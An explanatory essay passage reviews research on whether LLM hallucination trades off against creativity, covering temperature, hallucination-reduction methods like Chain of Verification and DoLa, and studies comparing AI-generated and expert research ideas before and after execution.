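*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) treats hallucination as a possible source of creativity and suggests developing models' capacity for it in a "divergent phase" of generating ideas. This idea has some merit, since a search needs unusual candidates and most of them will be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues found that sometimes adding weaker models could work better than using only their best ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

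But a wrong candidate doesn't have to be a hallucination. A model can propose a program that it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, and the evaluator will test it just the same. The search requires varied candidates, which a model can propose without overstating its confidence. Abstention is more of a problem. Caution that suits a pharmacist would be harmful here, because a model that declines whenever it is less than 75% sure would never submit the attempts that make such a search succeed.

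The post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested were more often confidently wrong than the base models, and mostly repeated the same false names on new attempts. If hallucination were a necessary result of variety, these less varied models should have hallucinated less.

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model write stories at different temperatures. Higher temperatures, which make output more random, were only weakly associated with novelty and moderately associated with incoherence. The study covered one model and one kind of task, but it suggests that randomness by itself is a poor way to get original work.

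Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested the trade-off more directly. They took models with 1 to 70 billion weights and applied three methods designed to reduce hallucination. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's scores for the next token from a later layer's and uses the result to choose the token. The third method is retrieval.

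The researchers measured originality on programming problems as the share of techniques in a solution that didn't appear in any of about 30 human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely the text repeated short runs of words.

| Method | Change in originality, programming | Change in variety, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up 2–4% in two models, up to 12.5% in the smallest, mixed in Mistral 7B | Up about 2–8% |
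| DoLa | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% | Down about 2–8% |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

One method raised originality and another lowered it, although the researchers had expected all three to reduce creativity. Most of the changes were small. The experiment also didn't count false statements, so it doesn't show how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks. The programming measure gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work.

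Banerjee and colleagues suspected that DoLa lowers originality because it subtracts signals from early layers that help produce it. They found that activity in early layers was better at predicting original solutions. Strengthening the layers most associated with originality and weakening those least associated with it made several models' solutions more original without making them less correct.

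### Research ideas without a cheap test

Many creative tasks have no quick verifier. A proposal for a scientific study may look excellent and then fail when someone carries it out.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested exploratory work by a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 specialists in language processing to write research ideas or review them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than the experts' ideas (5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

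Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct, so making more attempts added very little new material.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 specialists carry out ideas assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

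The first round of reviews had been a leaky verifier, because reviewers could judge from a proposal whether an idea sounded new but not whether it would work. This helped the AI's ideas more than the human ones. A weak idea isn't a hallucination, but it can mislead in a similar way, by being more convincing on paper than it turns out to be in practice.

A better test was available, but at 100 hours per idea, testing 5,000 ideas would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. Newer models may produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and coding agents could now run many of these experiments with much less human work. Someone would still have to check that the agents had run them properly.
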